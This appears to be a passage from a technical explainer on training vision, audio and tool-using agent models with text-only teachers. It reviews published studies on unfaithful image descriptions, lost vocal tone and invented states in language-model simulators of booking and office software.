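The gains in maths did not extend to spatial questions. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested Vision-R1 on five sets of questions about things like the positions of objects. On all five, it scored 1.0 to 6.8 points below the model it was built from. Suppressing its chain of thought changed its scores by at most 2.3 points, so the length of its reasoning was probably not the main cause. The result fits a teacher that could improve the student's reasoning but not its perception of images, although reinforcement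 learning on maths problems may also have reduced the student's spatial ability.

### What an answer filter lets through

Filtering on final answers removes many bad examples, but it can keep those whose reasoning misdescribes the image and still reaches the correct answer. In the Kiribati example, R1 suggested a number from general knowledge. If that number had matched the chart, the example would have passed the filter.

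Guesses pass the filter more often when a question has few possible answers. Suppose one description in five leaves out the detail that a four-option question depends on, and R1 then picks an option at random but is otherwise always right. Of every 100 examples, the filter keeps 80 good ones and 5 lucky guesses, so about 6% of the examples kept reach the right answer without the necessary evidence. The filter also doesn't remove errors that don't affect the answer. If a description gives the wrong colour for a triangle and the question is about its area, the student trains on the wrong colour.

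To measure such errors, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, divided chains of thought into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which work with what has already been described. A perception step is visually faithful if the image supports it. Their measure is

unfaithful perception rate = unfaithful perception steps / all perception steps

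Claude 4 Sonnet, which received the image, labelled the steps. Two people also labelled the reasoning for 300 questions. The model's labels agreed with theirs at 0.93 (where 1 is perfect agreement) on which steps described the image, but only at 0.69 on whether those steps were faithful.

On MMVP, a test of visual perception, 8.4% of the perception steps from ThinkLite-VL, a 7B reasoning model, were unfaithful. If errors were independent, about 36% of chains with five perception steps would contain at least one error. Errors probably cluster in difficult pictures, so the actual share is likely lower. These figures describe a trained model's output, and the rate in Vision-R1's training data is unknown.

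Uppaal and colleagues also used a stronger model to find the unfaithful steps, then had ThinkLite-VL rewrite them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, the unfaithful rate fell to 1.7% and the share of correct answers rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the unfaithful rate fell to 2.1%, but the share of correct answers dropped to 32.0%. Describing an image correctly and answering correctly are therefore only loosely related, which is a problem for a filter that uses the answer as evidence about the description.

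A student may also learn to trust text over the image, because every example from such a pipeline treats a description as true. Zhao and colleagues added captions that pointed to a wrong answer and found that the accuracy of open reasoning models, including Vision-R1, fell substantially. Accuracy improved when the caption ended with a warning that it might be wrong. But the other models were trained differently, including one that was taught to reason with image coordinates, so the weakness is not specific to text-only teachers.

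### Reasoning data with no images

If R1's main contribution is its reasoning, a developer might not need images at this stage. In *ReVisual-R1*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on samples of 40,000 examples from four existing datasets. Two of them, Vision-R1's and the similar R1-OneVision, paired images with reasoning that a model had written from descriptions. The other two contained only written maths problems and their solutions. The text-only data improved the student more, even on maths tests with images.

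A text-only teacher receives all of a written maths problem, so its reasoning can't misdescribe a picture. The student loses little by not seeing images during this stage, because it has already learned to read them.

However, the text-only problems were also much harder. Chen and colleagues gave another reasoning model 100 questions from Vision-R1's data and 100 from one of the text-only sets. It solved 96% of the Vision-R1 questions, using 821 tokens on average, and 75% of the text-only ones, using 8,208. The experiment shows that hard text problems taught more than easy picture problems. Testing whether the descriptions did any harm would require comparing problems of equal difficulty.

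They then built a full model, also called ReVisual-R1, with a cold start of 283,000 text-only examples. That stage alone raised the student's average on six reasoning tests with images from 34.4% to 47.1%. Reinforcement learning, first with images and then without, added another 2.5 points. On a version of the MathVerse test that puts the problem inside the picture, the cold start raised the score from 38.7% to 51.9%, so the student could apply what it had learned from text to problems it read from images. The gain on MathVista was only 2.3 points.

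### Does better reasoning come from more attention to the image?

Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision*, propose an explanation for the success of text-only cold starts. As a language model processes each token, components called attention heads assign weights to the tokens before it, which determine how much each one contributes. Their visual attention score compares the weight on the image with the weight on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions:

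VAS = average of (attention to image tokens / attention to system tokens)

The average covers every layer, every head and every token of the user's input. Across ten models, its value on 200 MathVista questions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's average result on four maths tests. Models with a text-only cold start had high scores, while R1-OneVision, trained on reasoning about images, had almost the same attention pattern as the model it came from.

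The correlation is striking, but it is weak evidence that attention causes good reasoning. Six of the ten models form three pairs, each the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so there are fewer than ten independent cases. The models also differ in how much reasoning data they trained on and how hard it was. Training on long, difficult problems could improve a model's reasoning and change its attention without either change causing the other.

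The score is also an indirect measure. It rises if the model pays less attention to the system prompt, even if attention to the image stays the same. And because it is computed from the tokens of the user's input, it does not show whether the model attends to the image again while reasoning.

Luo and colleagues therefore changed the attention directly. Without retraining, they strengthened the contribution of image tokens inside three of the models and weakened that of system tokens. Scores on three maths tests improved by 1–2%. This is better evidence that attention affects performance, because the models' training and knowledge stayed the same. But the effect is small compared with the 12.7 points that ReVisual-R1's cold start added on a different set of tests, so attention probably explains only part of the benefit.

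### "Check the image again"

The same paper introduces AVAR, a method for training a student to use the image more. Its data pipeline has three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro describes the image in enough detail for a reader to redraw it. Its instructions forbid it to consider the question, so the description can't be tailored to the answer as it could in Vision-R1.
2. Qwen3-235B, a text-only model, solves the problem from the description and is told to check its own work.
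3. Qwen3-32B, also text-only, rewrites the solution as if its author had been looking at the picture.

In the third step, the model replaces "according to description" with "from the image structure" and inserts phrases such as "look back at the triangle" and "check the image again". The instructions require that readers be "unable to detect this is a text-based rewrite". They also forbid changing the reasoning or the numbers, or adding visual details that aren't in the description. The inserted phrases should therefore match the description, but they may not match the image.

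Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 30,600 of these examples and added terms to the training loss that favoured attention to the image over attention to the system prompt. They then used reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for attention to the image whenever the answer was correct.

| Stage | Visual attention score | Average of seven tests | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.5 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
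| Rewritten reasoning | 10.1 | 51.0 | 55.3 |
| With attention terms in the loss | 13.8 | 52.6 | 57.2 |
| With reinforcement learning and the attention reward | 18.9 | 56.1 | 59.5 |

A student trained on such data could learn to write "check the image again" without using the image any differently. The phrase never changes what comes next in the data, because the reasoning was complete before Qwen3-32B inserted it.

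Some evidence suggests that the student learned more than phrases. The attention score rose from 7.5 to 10.1 with the rewritten data alone, before anything in the training rewarded attention directly. The HallusionBench score improved by 4.6 points in the same step, which would be surprising if only the student's wording had changed. Some of the phrases may also stand for something real. When Qwen3-235B rechecked its work, it could consult the description again, just as the student can consult the image.

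But these results don't isolate the effect of the phrases. The rewritten data also came with accurate descriptions and a strong reasoner, and either could account for the gains. Data from R1-OneVision lowered the same student's average to 44.6%, but those examples differed in their questions and teachers as well as their wording. The direct test would have been to train a student on the solutions before they were rewritten, which Luo and colleagues did not do. The later increases in the attention score are weak evidence, because the training was by then optimising attention. The last stage, which brought half of the total gain, added ordinary reinforcement learning and the attention reward together, so the reward's own effect is unknown.

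A student model can learn to describe a visual step that it doesn't perform. In Yang, Naharas and colleagues' *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026), the teacher learned from reasoning that included extra images, such as enlarged details, and the student learned to imitate the teacher with only the original picture. The student then wrote about a "zoomed-in view" that didn't exist.

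That example also shows that a model's perception can improve even when its wording is false. The student recognized a baseball bat that both its teacher and the original model had taken for a walking stick. On four kinds of visual puzzle, the student averaged 75.5%, compared with 61.2% for the teacher, which didn't have the extra images at test time. A phrase about looking is therefore poor evidence of whether the model is using the picture. A better test would be to change the picture just before such a phrase and see whether the reasoning after it changes too.

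### Reasoning for robots

Text-only teachers have also written reasoning for robots. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a robot's control model to write a plan, the current subtask and the next movement before acting. Their recordings of robot arms at work contained no reasoning. A vision-language model described each scene, an object detector located the objects, and a program converted the arm's recorded motion into phrases such as "move left". Google's Gemini then wrote the plans and explanations from the instruction, the scene description and the motion phrases.

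The resulting model's success rate on difficult new tasks was 28 percentage points higher than that of OpenVLA, a comparable model that acted without written reasoning. The motion phrases are well grounded because they come from the robot's own measurements. The explanations are less certain because Gemini had to infer why the arm moved. If the operator moved the arm left to avoid a cup that the description omitted, the training data would give another reason or none.

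### Reasoning tied to image regions

Another way to address the problem is to tie each statement about the image to its evidence. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026), Zhang, Deng and colleagues train a student to give coordinates for the objects it mentions, as either a box or a single point. A program can then check the position given for "the blue mug", for example.

The pipeline starts with reasoning written by Qwen3-VL-Plus, a teacher model that sees the image, and keeps only reasoning that ends in the right answer. A language model lists the objects that the reasoning depends on, with enough context to distinguish, say, two red cars. A separate system uses SAM3, a model that outlines objects, to look for each one in the image, and checks the outlines against the image. The language model then marks where the reasoning mentions each object, and a program fills in the coordinates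 from the outlines. The language model never handles the coordinates, so it cannot invent them. The finished dataset has 19,909 examples with 107,613 marked mentions.

During reinforcement learning, a student that uses boxes gets a reward for the right answer and another for accurate boxes. For each object, the second reward is

IoU = area covered by both the student's boxes and the correct ones / area covered by either

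It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes don't overlap or the student never marks the object.

On MultihopSpatial, a test of spatial questions that take several steps, a 4B student trained this way scored 37.7%, up from 22.7% before training. A 27B model from the same family scored 30.9%. A student trained on the same reasoning without coordinates scored 4.8%, but that comparison exaggerates the benefit of coordinates, because the student's responses kept getting shorter during reinforcement learning and its performance collapsed.

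In a cleaner comparison, where all the students used boxes, the reward for accuracy improved results on all six tests, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. When students used points instead of boxes, the reward made no consistent difference, possibly because a point anywhere inside an object earns the same reward.

Coordinates make a claim easier to check, but the reward covers only the objects that the pipeline found. Zhang and colleagues chose not to penalise additional boxes because the student might find useful evidence that the pipeline had missed. A student can therefore draw a box around something that isn't there, like the model that located an absent woman in a painting, and still get the full reward if its other boxes and its answer are right.

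## What is lost when the teacher reads a transcript and does not hear the sound?

Suppose two people tell a voice assistant, "Great, they've moved the meeting to Friday." One is pleased because she needed more time, and the other is being sarcastic because he had Friday off. The recordings sound different but the transcripts are identical, so a teacher that reads only transcripts has no basis for answering the two differently. A reply like "Good news! Shall I add it to your calendar?" would suit the first speaker but annoy the second.

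The developer pairs the teacher's cheerful reply with both the sincere and the sarcastic recording, so a student that imitates it learns to ignore the tone of "Great", even if it can tell the recordings apart. The same happens with two photographs that share a caption. A caption that leaves out a clock can still be true, but a cheerful reply to a sarcastic remark is a mistake. The teacher could avoid that mistake with a reply that suits both speakers, such as "Shall I update your calendar?", but the student would still learn to ignore the tone.

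### Replies written from transcripts

The explicit aim of training in *BLSP* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2023) was for a language model to respond to a recording exactly as it would respond to the transcript. The teacher, a version of Llama 2 7B, read transcripts and continued each one in fewer than 40 words. The student was the same language model with a speech encoder attached. Training on 8.8 million pairs of recordings and continuations changed only the connector between the encoder and the language model.

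This method worked well for the words. ChatGPT read the transcripts of 1,460 recordings, wrote a question about each, and judged 88.5% of the student's answers acceptable. The same language model scored 88.6% when it read the output of a speech recogniser trained on the same recordings, and 94.5% when it read correct transcripts. A student that learned to transcribe the recordings, instead of continuing them, gave no acceptable answers because it ignored its instructions. But a judge that reads only text cannot detect when a reply misses the speaker's tone, and the paper lists emotion and tone among the things its method does not address.

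Most of the same researchers measured the loss a year later in *BLSP-Emo* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). They asked models to pick the speaker's emotion from five options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three collections of recordings.

| Model | RAVDESS | IEMOCAP | MELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the correct transcript | 11.1 | 54.8 | 54.0 |
| BLSP, which hears the recording | 11.1 | 52.8 | 53.1 |
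| BLSP-Emo, after training with emotion labels | 72.0 | 76.0 | 57.3 |

How much a transcript loses depends heavily on the kind of speech. In RAVDESS, actors speak the same two bland sentences in every emotion, so the words don't help identify the emotion. One in nine of the recordings for these five emotions is neutral, so a model that always answered "neutral" would score 11.1%. BLSP did no better, although it received the sound. In MELD, which consists of dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, the words often reveal the emotion, and the transcript-trained student was only four points behind.

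For BLSP-Emo, the teacher received each transcript with an emotion label chosen by people, and continued the sentence in that emotion. The student then trained on about 70,000 recordings, learning to produce each continuation from the recording alone. This stage also trained the speech encoder and part of the language model, and added a separate loss for predicting the label, so the improvement can't be attributed to the written continuations alone.

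Another student learned only to output the label. It recognised emotions almost as well, scoring 70.5% on RAVDESS, but GPT-4 rated the quality of its replies 1.9 out of 10, compared with 8.8 for BLSP-Emo's. So the text-only teacher mainly kept the student able to hold a conversation. GPT-4's rating of the replies' empathy rose only slightly, from 7.1 to 7.7, and a language model that read only the transcript had scored 7.4.

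### Lessons written from sound labels and captions

General sounds, such as a dog's bark, have no transcript, so the teacher reads labels or captions. To create training data for LTU ("Listen, Think, and Understand"), a 2023 model, a language model read such annotations and wrote open-ended questions and answers about each clip. For WavCaps, ChatGPT turned the descriptions attached to clips in sound libraries into captions averaging about eight words.

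The LTU recipe did not transfer well to speech. *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested LTU-AS, a successor that also covers speech, on the 48 tasks of the Dynamic-SUPERB benchmark. LTU-AS averaged 36.1%, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 51.7% from transcripts alone. The paper attributes this mainly to the mismatch between teacher and student, because a student that must imitate another model's style while learning to process audio gradually loses abilities it already had. LTU-AS followed only 29% of instructions about the format of its answers.

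Captions of sounds often omit the words that a transcript would keep, reducing speech to "somebody is speaking". Xiaomi's MiLM Plus team (2025), in *MiDashengLM*, tried to capture both the words and the sound. Specialised models labelled each clip with its sound events, transcript, emotions, musical genre and mood, tempo, echo and recording quality, and DeepSeek-R1 combined these labels into one caption. The dataset covers 38,000 hours. One caption quotes a lyric about a zombie who wants "your heart, not your brain" and credits the song with "a dash of dark romance". The romance could come from the lyric or from the label for the music's mood, and the caption doesn't show which. A teacher that reads both could attribute the mood of the words to the sound.

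### Transcripts with tags

The DeSTA models add tags to the transcript. The first, *DeSTA* (2024), used the speaker's gender, pitch, volume and speed. By 2025, Lu and colleagues had assembled 7,000 hours of speech, sounds and music from 50 datasets, with tags for emotion, accent, age, background noise and more. In one example, the teacher reads "If not me, then who?", followed by tags for a sad woman speaking slowly and very quietly. Asked to describe the clip, Llama 3.1 describes a melancholic tone "questioning one's identity and purpose". The sadness tag supports the melancholic tone, but Llama made up the part about identity and purpose.

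The teacher was again the student's own language model, which avoids the mismatch of styles. After training on 5 million of these examples, the student correctly answered 63.7% of Dynamic-SUPERB's questions about emotion and other aspects of delivery. Llama got 40.5% from transcripts, and Qwen2-Audio, which trained on 510,000 hours of audio, got 29.2%. The student did slightly worse than Llama on questions about voice disorders and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). Lu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of suitable tags.

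Another of their baselines shows that a description leaves out a lot even when the model writing it has heard the recording. The trained student wrote a detailed caption of each clip, and Llama received the caption with a transcript. Llama answered 45.9% of the questions about delivery correctly, while the student, which contains the same Llama model, answered 63.7% correctly directly from the sound. On these questions, adding the caption closed only about a quarter of the gap between using the transcript alone and using the sound. Across all 48 tasks, it closed about half.

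More detailed descriptions do better. Bhosale, Seetharaman and colleagues (2026), in *TAC2*, trained a model to write a timeline of each recording, with the speakers' words, emotions, accents, pitch and loudness, and the words they stressed. A text-only model given these timelines scored 81.9% on MMSU, a test of understanding speech, and 77.8% on its perception questions. Four open models that heard the recordings scored at most 66.2% overall and 55.7% on the perception questions. The text-only model was also a stronger language model than the ones inside those four, which would help most with reasoning, but it couldn't have answered the perception questions without the timelines' details. A teacher given such timelines would probably know how each speaker had said "Great", but it would know less about music, where the timelines were weaker.

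A text-only teacher with good tags can be better than one that hears the sound. *CAAD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained one small speech model on text that a language model wrote from tags, and another on text that a larger speech model wrote from the sound. The first averaged 50.4% on Dynamic-SUPERB and the second 46.8%. Both students also learned from the word-by-word probabilities of a teacher that heard the recordings, so only the source of the text differed. As with the expert captions of medical scans, the tags were evidently more reliable than the larger speech model's perception.

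### Captioning sounds without any sound

In *Training Audio Captioning Models Without Audio*, Deshmukh, Elizalde and colleagues (2023) trained the student, a captioning model, without any recordings. They used CLAP, a pair of encoders already trained to give a sound and its caption similar numerical representations. During training, the text encoder converted a caption into such a representation, and the student learned to reconstruct the caption from it. After training, they replaced the text encoder with the audio encoder so that the student could caption sounds.

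The two kinds of representation don't match exactly, so random noise was added during training to make the captioner tolerate the difference. On AudioCaps, a collection of captioned sounds, it scored 0.437 on SPIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, compared with 0.455 for the same design trained on the recordings. On Clotho, another collection, the design scored 0.256 when trained without recordings and 0.261 when trained with them.

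The experiment still depended on sound, however. CLAP had been trained on millions of sounds paired with text, and the people who wrote the captions had listened to the clips. The experiment shows that a developer with a good pair of encoders can add new captions without new recordings. Adding WavCaps, whose captions ChatGPT wrote without hearing the clips, changed the scores little, raising the one on AudioCaps to 0.438 and lowering the one on Clotho to 0.247.

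### Is it the data or the architecture?

BLSP's failure on RAVDESS could mean that its encoder discarded the emotion or that the rest of the model didn't use it. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for speaking style inside several other audio models. They used recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering. They trained a simple classifier at each layer to identify the style from the model's internal activity, then asked the model to describe the tone. Guessing would be right 14% of the time.

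| Model | Classifier, late in the encoder | Classifier, last layer | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82% | 79% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85% | 74% | 54% |
| Chroma | 85% | 60% | 23% |

In Qwen2-Audio, the style survives almost intact to the last layer and then hardly affects the answer. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including laughing and whispering. To measure this reliance on words, Koduru and colleagues calculated

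leakage = NMI(answer, words) / [NMI(answer, words) + NMI(answer, style)]

where NMI is mutual information rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The ratio was 0.98 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.84 for Chroma and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-Omni. It is biased towards words, because the recordings contain many more sentences than styles. Grouping the sentences into seven clusters lowered the ratios to 0.79, 0.32 and 0.02, so the order is more trustworthy than the values.

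The gap between the classifier's results and the models' answers is also somewhat exaggerated. The classifier was trained on the seven labels, while the models chose their own words, and Qwen2.5-Omni lost marks for calling sad speech "sleepy". But vocabulary can't explain why Qwen2-Audio recognised only 1% of the whispers, since the question included "whispering" as an example.

Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Qwen2.5-Omni having learned to speak as well as write text, while Qwen2-Audio learned only to write text. The two models have nearly identical encoders, but their connectors and training data differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. It also doesn't test teacher-written data directly.

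In *Teaching LLMs to Hear Who Spoke What*, Shi, Fan and colleagues (2026) built models with and without a speech encoder, and trained some of each on transcripts labelled for emotion, gender and speaker before the final fine-tuning. The labelled stage raised accuracy on emotions from 51.7% to 72.3% with the encoder, and from 64.3% to 75.7% without it. Removing the encoder raised accuracy by 12.7 points without the labelled stage, but by only 3.4 points with it. The labelled stage therefore mattered more, though part of its benefit may come from extra training. For a separate task, working out who is speaking, Shi and colleagues did compare against models given the same recordings with transcripts only, and the labels still helped.

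A small amount of labelled data can also teach a model to describe features of speech that it already detects. Bhosale and colleagues' base model named emotions correctly 15% of the time and answered "neutral" for 76% of the clips, although none was neutral. Training a small add-on with fewer than 10,000 labelled examples raised accuracy to 59%. With similar add-ons for pitch, loudness, stress and accent, the model's early layers hardly changed, which suggests that it already detected these features and mostly learned to describe them.

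Hearing the sound doesn't prevent a teacher from passing on the neglect. Chen, Lin and colleagues gave speech models misleading written descriptions of a speaker's emotion. A student that had copied its hearing teacher in the usual way then got every question wrong that it had answered correctly without the description. Their remedy was to run the teacher both with and without the audio and to train the student towards

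ẑ = (1 + α)z⁺ − αz⁻

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the teacher's scores for the next token with and without the sound, and α sets how strongly to subtract what the teacher would have written anyway. The student then answered 11.8% of the questions with misleading descriptions correctly, up from 0.5%. Its accuracy with truthful descriptions fell from 96.9% to 82.8%, as one would expect of a model that relies less on text.

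Better data isn't always enough. In *TVPara*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on the same corrected captions of speech from television series. In SALMONN, the correlation between the volume the model reported and the actual loudness of the clip rose from 0.03 to 0.85. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it stayed at about 0.03, and the model learned only which volume the captions mentioned most often. The researchers suspect the cause is Qwen2.5-Omni's connector, which has about 1/690 as many trainable weights as SALMONN's.

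### What annotators removed from machine captions

SALMONN drafted the TVPara captions from the audio, and GPT-4o-mini then polished the wording from the text alone. Professional annotators listened to the clips, deleted emotions that the audio did not support, added what was missing and corrected other errors. At first they changed about 38% of the drafts. After the researchers fine-tuned the drafting model on about 50 hours of corrected speech, that share fell to about 17%.

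These figures count every kind of correction, so the share of captions with an invented emotion must be lower. They are also a poor guide to what a transcript-based teacher would add, since the model that wrote the drafts had access to the audio. And they may understate the errors, because annotators correcting a plausible draft can miss mistakes. Two annotators independently checked the first hour and agreed on whether the caption needed correcting for 87% of the clips.

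The dataset also includes longer clips, for which GPT-4o-mini merged the corrected captions of three to five consecutive utterances without hearing the audio. Annotators changed only about 4% of these merged captions in a five-hour sample. The model added few errors when it worked from captions already corrected by people who had listened to the recordings.

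## What happens when the teacher sees a log and not the system's state?

A log is the transcript of an AI agent's work. It contains the agent's commands to a computer system, called actions, and the system's replies, called observations. It does not contain the system's state, which is all the data stored inside the system. Suppose an airline customer wants to move her flight from Thursday to Friday. The agent's search for Friday flights is an action, and the booking system's reply, a list of three flights with prices, is an observation. The state is everything in the booking system's database, including the customer's fare and the number of seats left on every flight.

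If s is the state and a is the action, the system produces a new state s′ and an observation o:

s′ = T(s, a)

o = O(s, a)

*Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai et al., 2025) treats every such command as either reading from a database or writing to it. The search only reads, so the state stays the same. Changing the flight is a write that takes a seat from Friday's flight, returns one to Thursday's, charges the difference in fare and adds an entry to the payment record. The observation may be just "Reservation changed."

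A language model that continues the log has the earlier actions and observations but not the state s, and many databases fit the same log. If nobody has asked about Friday yet, Friday's flights may be empty or full, so the model has to guess and then stay consistent with its guess. Once it has written that two seats are left and the agent has booked one, a later search should find one seat. A database keeps track of the count automatically, but the model has to work it out again from the log.

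Many simulators, the language models that stand in for a tool or website, work this way. *CM2* (2026) calls them the dominant approach to training tool-using agents by reinforcement learning. Some simulators get less than the full log. The one in *PhGPO* (2026) receives the user's request, the current command and a shortened history, which can omit a booking made early in a long conversation. In reinforcement learning, the student also attempts the same task many times, and the same search may return different flights on each attempt. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) addresses this inconsistency by keeping a record of earlier commands and replies for each task and including it in the simulator's prompt.

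### Whole episodes written by one model

In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write everything, including both sides of the conversation and the system's replies. Their method, Simia, starts from seed trajectories, which are existing logs of agents completing tasks. For customer service they had about 1,500 airline seeds and 3,500 from a shop, and turned them into 90,000 new episodes in four steps:

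1. A language model discards seeds with unfinished tasks, inconsistent reasoning or faulty formatting.
2. A program builds a prompt from one seed, the specifications of the available tools, the company's rules and the required format.
3. GPT-5 or o4-mini writes a complete new episode in one go, with the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning and commands, and the system's replies.
4. A program repairs broken formatting and discards episodes that use tools that don't exist.

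No step checks whether the replies agree with each other or with how a real booking system behaves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the data can be no more correct than the model that wrote them.

In one case, the simulator had to guess the reply to a command requesting the details of a customer, nina_cho_7712, because the example log didn't include that command. It used details from a reservation and reasoned that the other fields "can be filled with plausible data". Its reply gave her birth date as 22 March 1990 and her address as 123 Main St, New York.

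Li and colleagues tested their student models on τ²-Bench, where an agent uses working tools to help simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Airline | Retail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 31.6 | 23.8 |
| Seed data only | 22.7 | 48.7 | 35.7 |
| Simulated episodes | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.3 |
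| Simulated episodes, then simulated reinforcement learning | 49.0 | 52.9 | 51.0 |

The simulated episodes more than doubled the student's average score, and a 32-billion-weight student reached 58.9%, above GPT-4o's 54.2%. The 8-billion-weight student's gain over seed data was largest on the airline tasks, which had the fewest real logs. It gained 24 points there, compared with 3 in retail.

The comparison in the table also involves 18 times as much simulated data as seed data. When Li and colleagues trained another student, Qwen2.5-7B, on 5,000 examples of one kind or the other, it still did better with the simulated ones on τ²-Bench and about as well on two other groups of tests. The results also depended on the teacher's skill. After training on 15,000 episodes from GPT-5, that student scored 30% on airline tasks and 40.2% on retail, compared with 20% and 28.7% after training on the same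 number from o4-mini. The 5,000 seeds had given it 22% and 38.7%, so for retail, o4-mini's larger simulated dataset was clearly worse than the real logs.

### An invented answer and an invented world

The teacher invented Nina Cho's birth date, just as a text-only teacher invents a helmet for a cyclist in a photograph. The student learns to write about the helmet, which the photograph in front of it may contradict. The birth date doesn't cause this problem because it is in the system's reply, which the student only reads. If the agent in the episode then asks the customer to confirm that she was born on 22 March 1990, the question is consistent with everything the student has been shown. With a real customer, the system will return her real birth date, and the same habit of copying the date from the reply will produce a correct question.

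Leaving out the customer's messages, the probability of a simulated episode is a product over its steps:

P(episode) = Π π_T(a_t | h_t) × p̂(o_t | h_t, a_t)

Here h_t is the log before step t, π_T is how the teacher chooses actions when it writes the agent's part, and p̂ is how it makes up replies when it writes the system's part. Simia trains the student only on the agent's turns, so the student learns to imitate π_T, not p̂. Mistakes in p̂ change which situations the student practises in, but the teacher's response to each situation can still be correct.

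An agent's turn can still contain an invented answer. If the agent promises the customer a $200 refund and no earlier message mentions that amount, the student learns to make up refunds. Simia's format checks would not catch the invented amount.

An invented environment can harm training when it responds differently from the real system. Suppose the simulated airline lets customers change any ticket, while the real one refuses changes to its cheapest fares. Each episode makes sense on its own, but the student never learns to check the fare first or to recover from a refusal. Simia may be prone to this because one model writes both the command and the reply, so the reply will tend to be the one the command was written to get. Li and colleagues themselves warn that simulation may introduce biases that differ from real deployments.

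The risk is greater in reinforcement learning, where the student no longer imitates a teacher's choices. Training makes actions more probable if they lead to success, and p̂ determines what they lead to. If a shortcut works only in the simulated airline, a student that finds it will learn to use it.

Simia's own reinforcement learning doesn't show such harm, but it was a mild test. On τ²-Bench, the training added less than two points to the 8B student's average. The simulator had a reference conversation to copy results from, and made up "reasonable results" only when the reference lacked them. On OfficeBench, a test of office tasks that involve several applications, Li and colleagues compared simulated training with training in the real software. Simulated training scored higher, with 64.7% against 60.8% on tasks with two applications and 34.5% against 28.6% on tasks with three. The scores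 are consistent with test sets of about 50 tasks each, so the difference would be only two or three tasks per set. This simulator also received the task's files and data, so it didn't have to infer the state from the log alone.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the simulator's more helpful replies. When an action failed, the real software returned a fixed error message, while the simulator explained the problem, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. A student may learn faster from such explanations, even though the real software will never provide them.

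### Can a language model keep track of a database?

If a simulated world is weakest in how it changes, it matters how well language models predict those changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 commands from 167 small software environments, such as a login system and a mutual-fund manager. The researchers actually ran each command and recorded the state before and after.

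Each of seven models then received the command, the program code that carries it out, and the complete state before the command ran. The model had to predict the reply and list every change to the state. A state prediction counted as correct only if applying the listed changes to the old state gave exactly the recorded new state. The table shows the percentage of correct state predictions, grouped by how many changes the command actually made.

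| Model | None | 1–2 changes | 3–6 changes | 7–12 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 22 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 40 | 12 | 16 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 44 | 14 | 28 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99 | 50 | 16 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100 | 46 | 17 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 40 | 17.5 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 48 | 17.5 | 18 |

These failures come from a lack of skill, not a degraded view, because every model had the full state and the code. A simulator that works from a log has the same difficulty and also has to guess the starting state.

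The high scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because a model that always predicted no change would score 100% there. That model would score 25% on the whole test, where the seven models scored 32.5% to 42.3%. Some of the seven predicted no change even for commands that altered many fields.

Scores in the last column are often higher than in the one before because some large changes are repetitive. Blocking ten consecutive days in a rental calendar makes ten changes, but they all follow one pattern. Changes of different kinds are harder, especially when they happen as side effects. Among failures with three or more changes that called for a new record, models left it out in 68–79% of cases. In the airline example, this would be like moving the passenger to Friday without adding the entry to the payment record.

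The replies were much more accurate than the state predictions. On commands that changed the state, five of the seven models got the reply exactly right 64–82% of the time. The other two often returned the right message in the wrong format. For four of the models, at least half of the failures with three or more changes still had a perfect reply. In a long episode, the agent would read "Reservation changed" and see no sign of a problem until a later reply contradicted it.

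Some replies were wrong because the models followed their general knowledge instead of the code. One command added three wildlife sightings, and the real program accepted them all. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Three other models rejected valid latitudes. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that a task was already complete when the state showed it as "in progress". A student trained on such replies would practise handling refusals that the real system never gives.

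### How strict was the test?

Exact matching somewhat understates the models' accuracy, because some values depend on when the command runs. One command verified a one-time password and changed five fields, including the time of verification. Qwen3.5 identified all five, but the time it predicted was 34 seconds off, so the prediction counted as a failure. That error would hardly matter for training an agent.

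Liu and colleagues report that 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes involved a value of this kind, depending on the model. Even if all of those failures had counted as correct, GPT-5.4 would have predicted the state correctly for about 42% of these commands and DeepSeek-V3.2 for about 30%. These estimates are generous because many of the predictions also had other errors. In the password example, every model except Qwen3.5 missed at least one other field.

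The models in the table answered without first writing out their reasoning. When Liu and colleagues switched reasoning on, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 10% to 19% on all the commands that changed the state, but no other model changed by more than 2.5 points. The best model, Qwen3.5, reached 24.7%.

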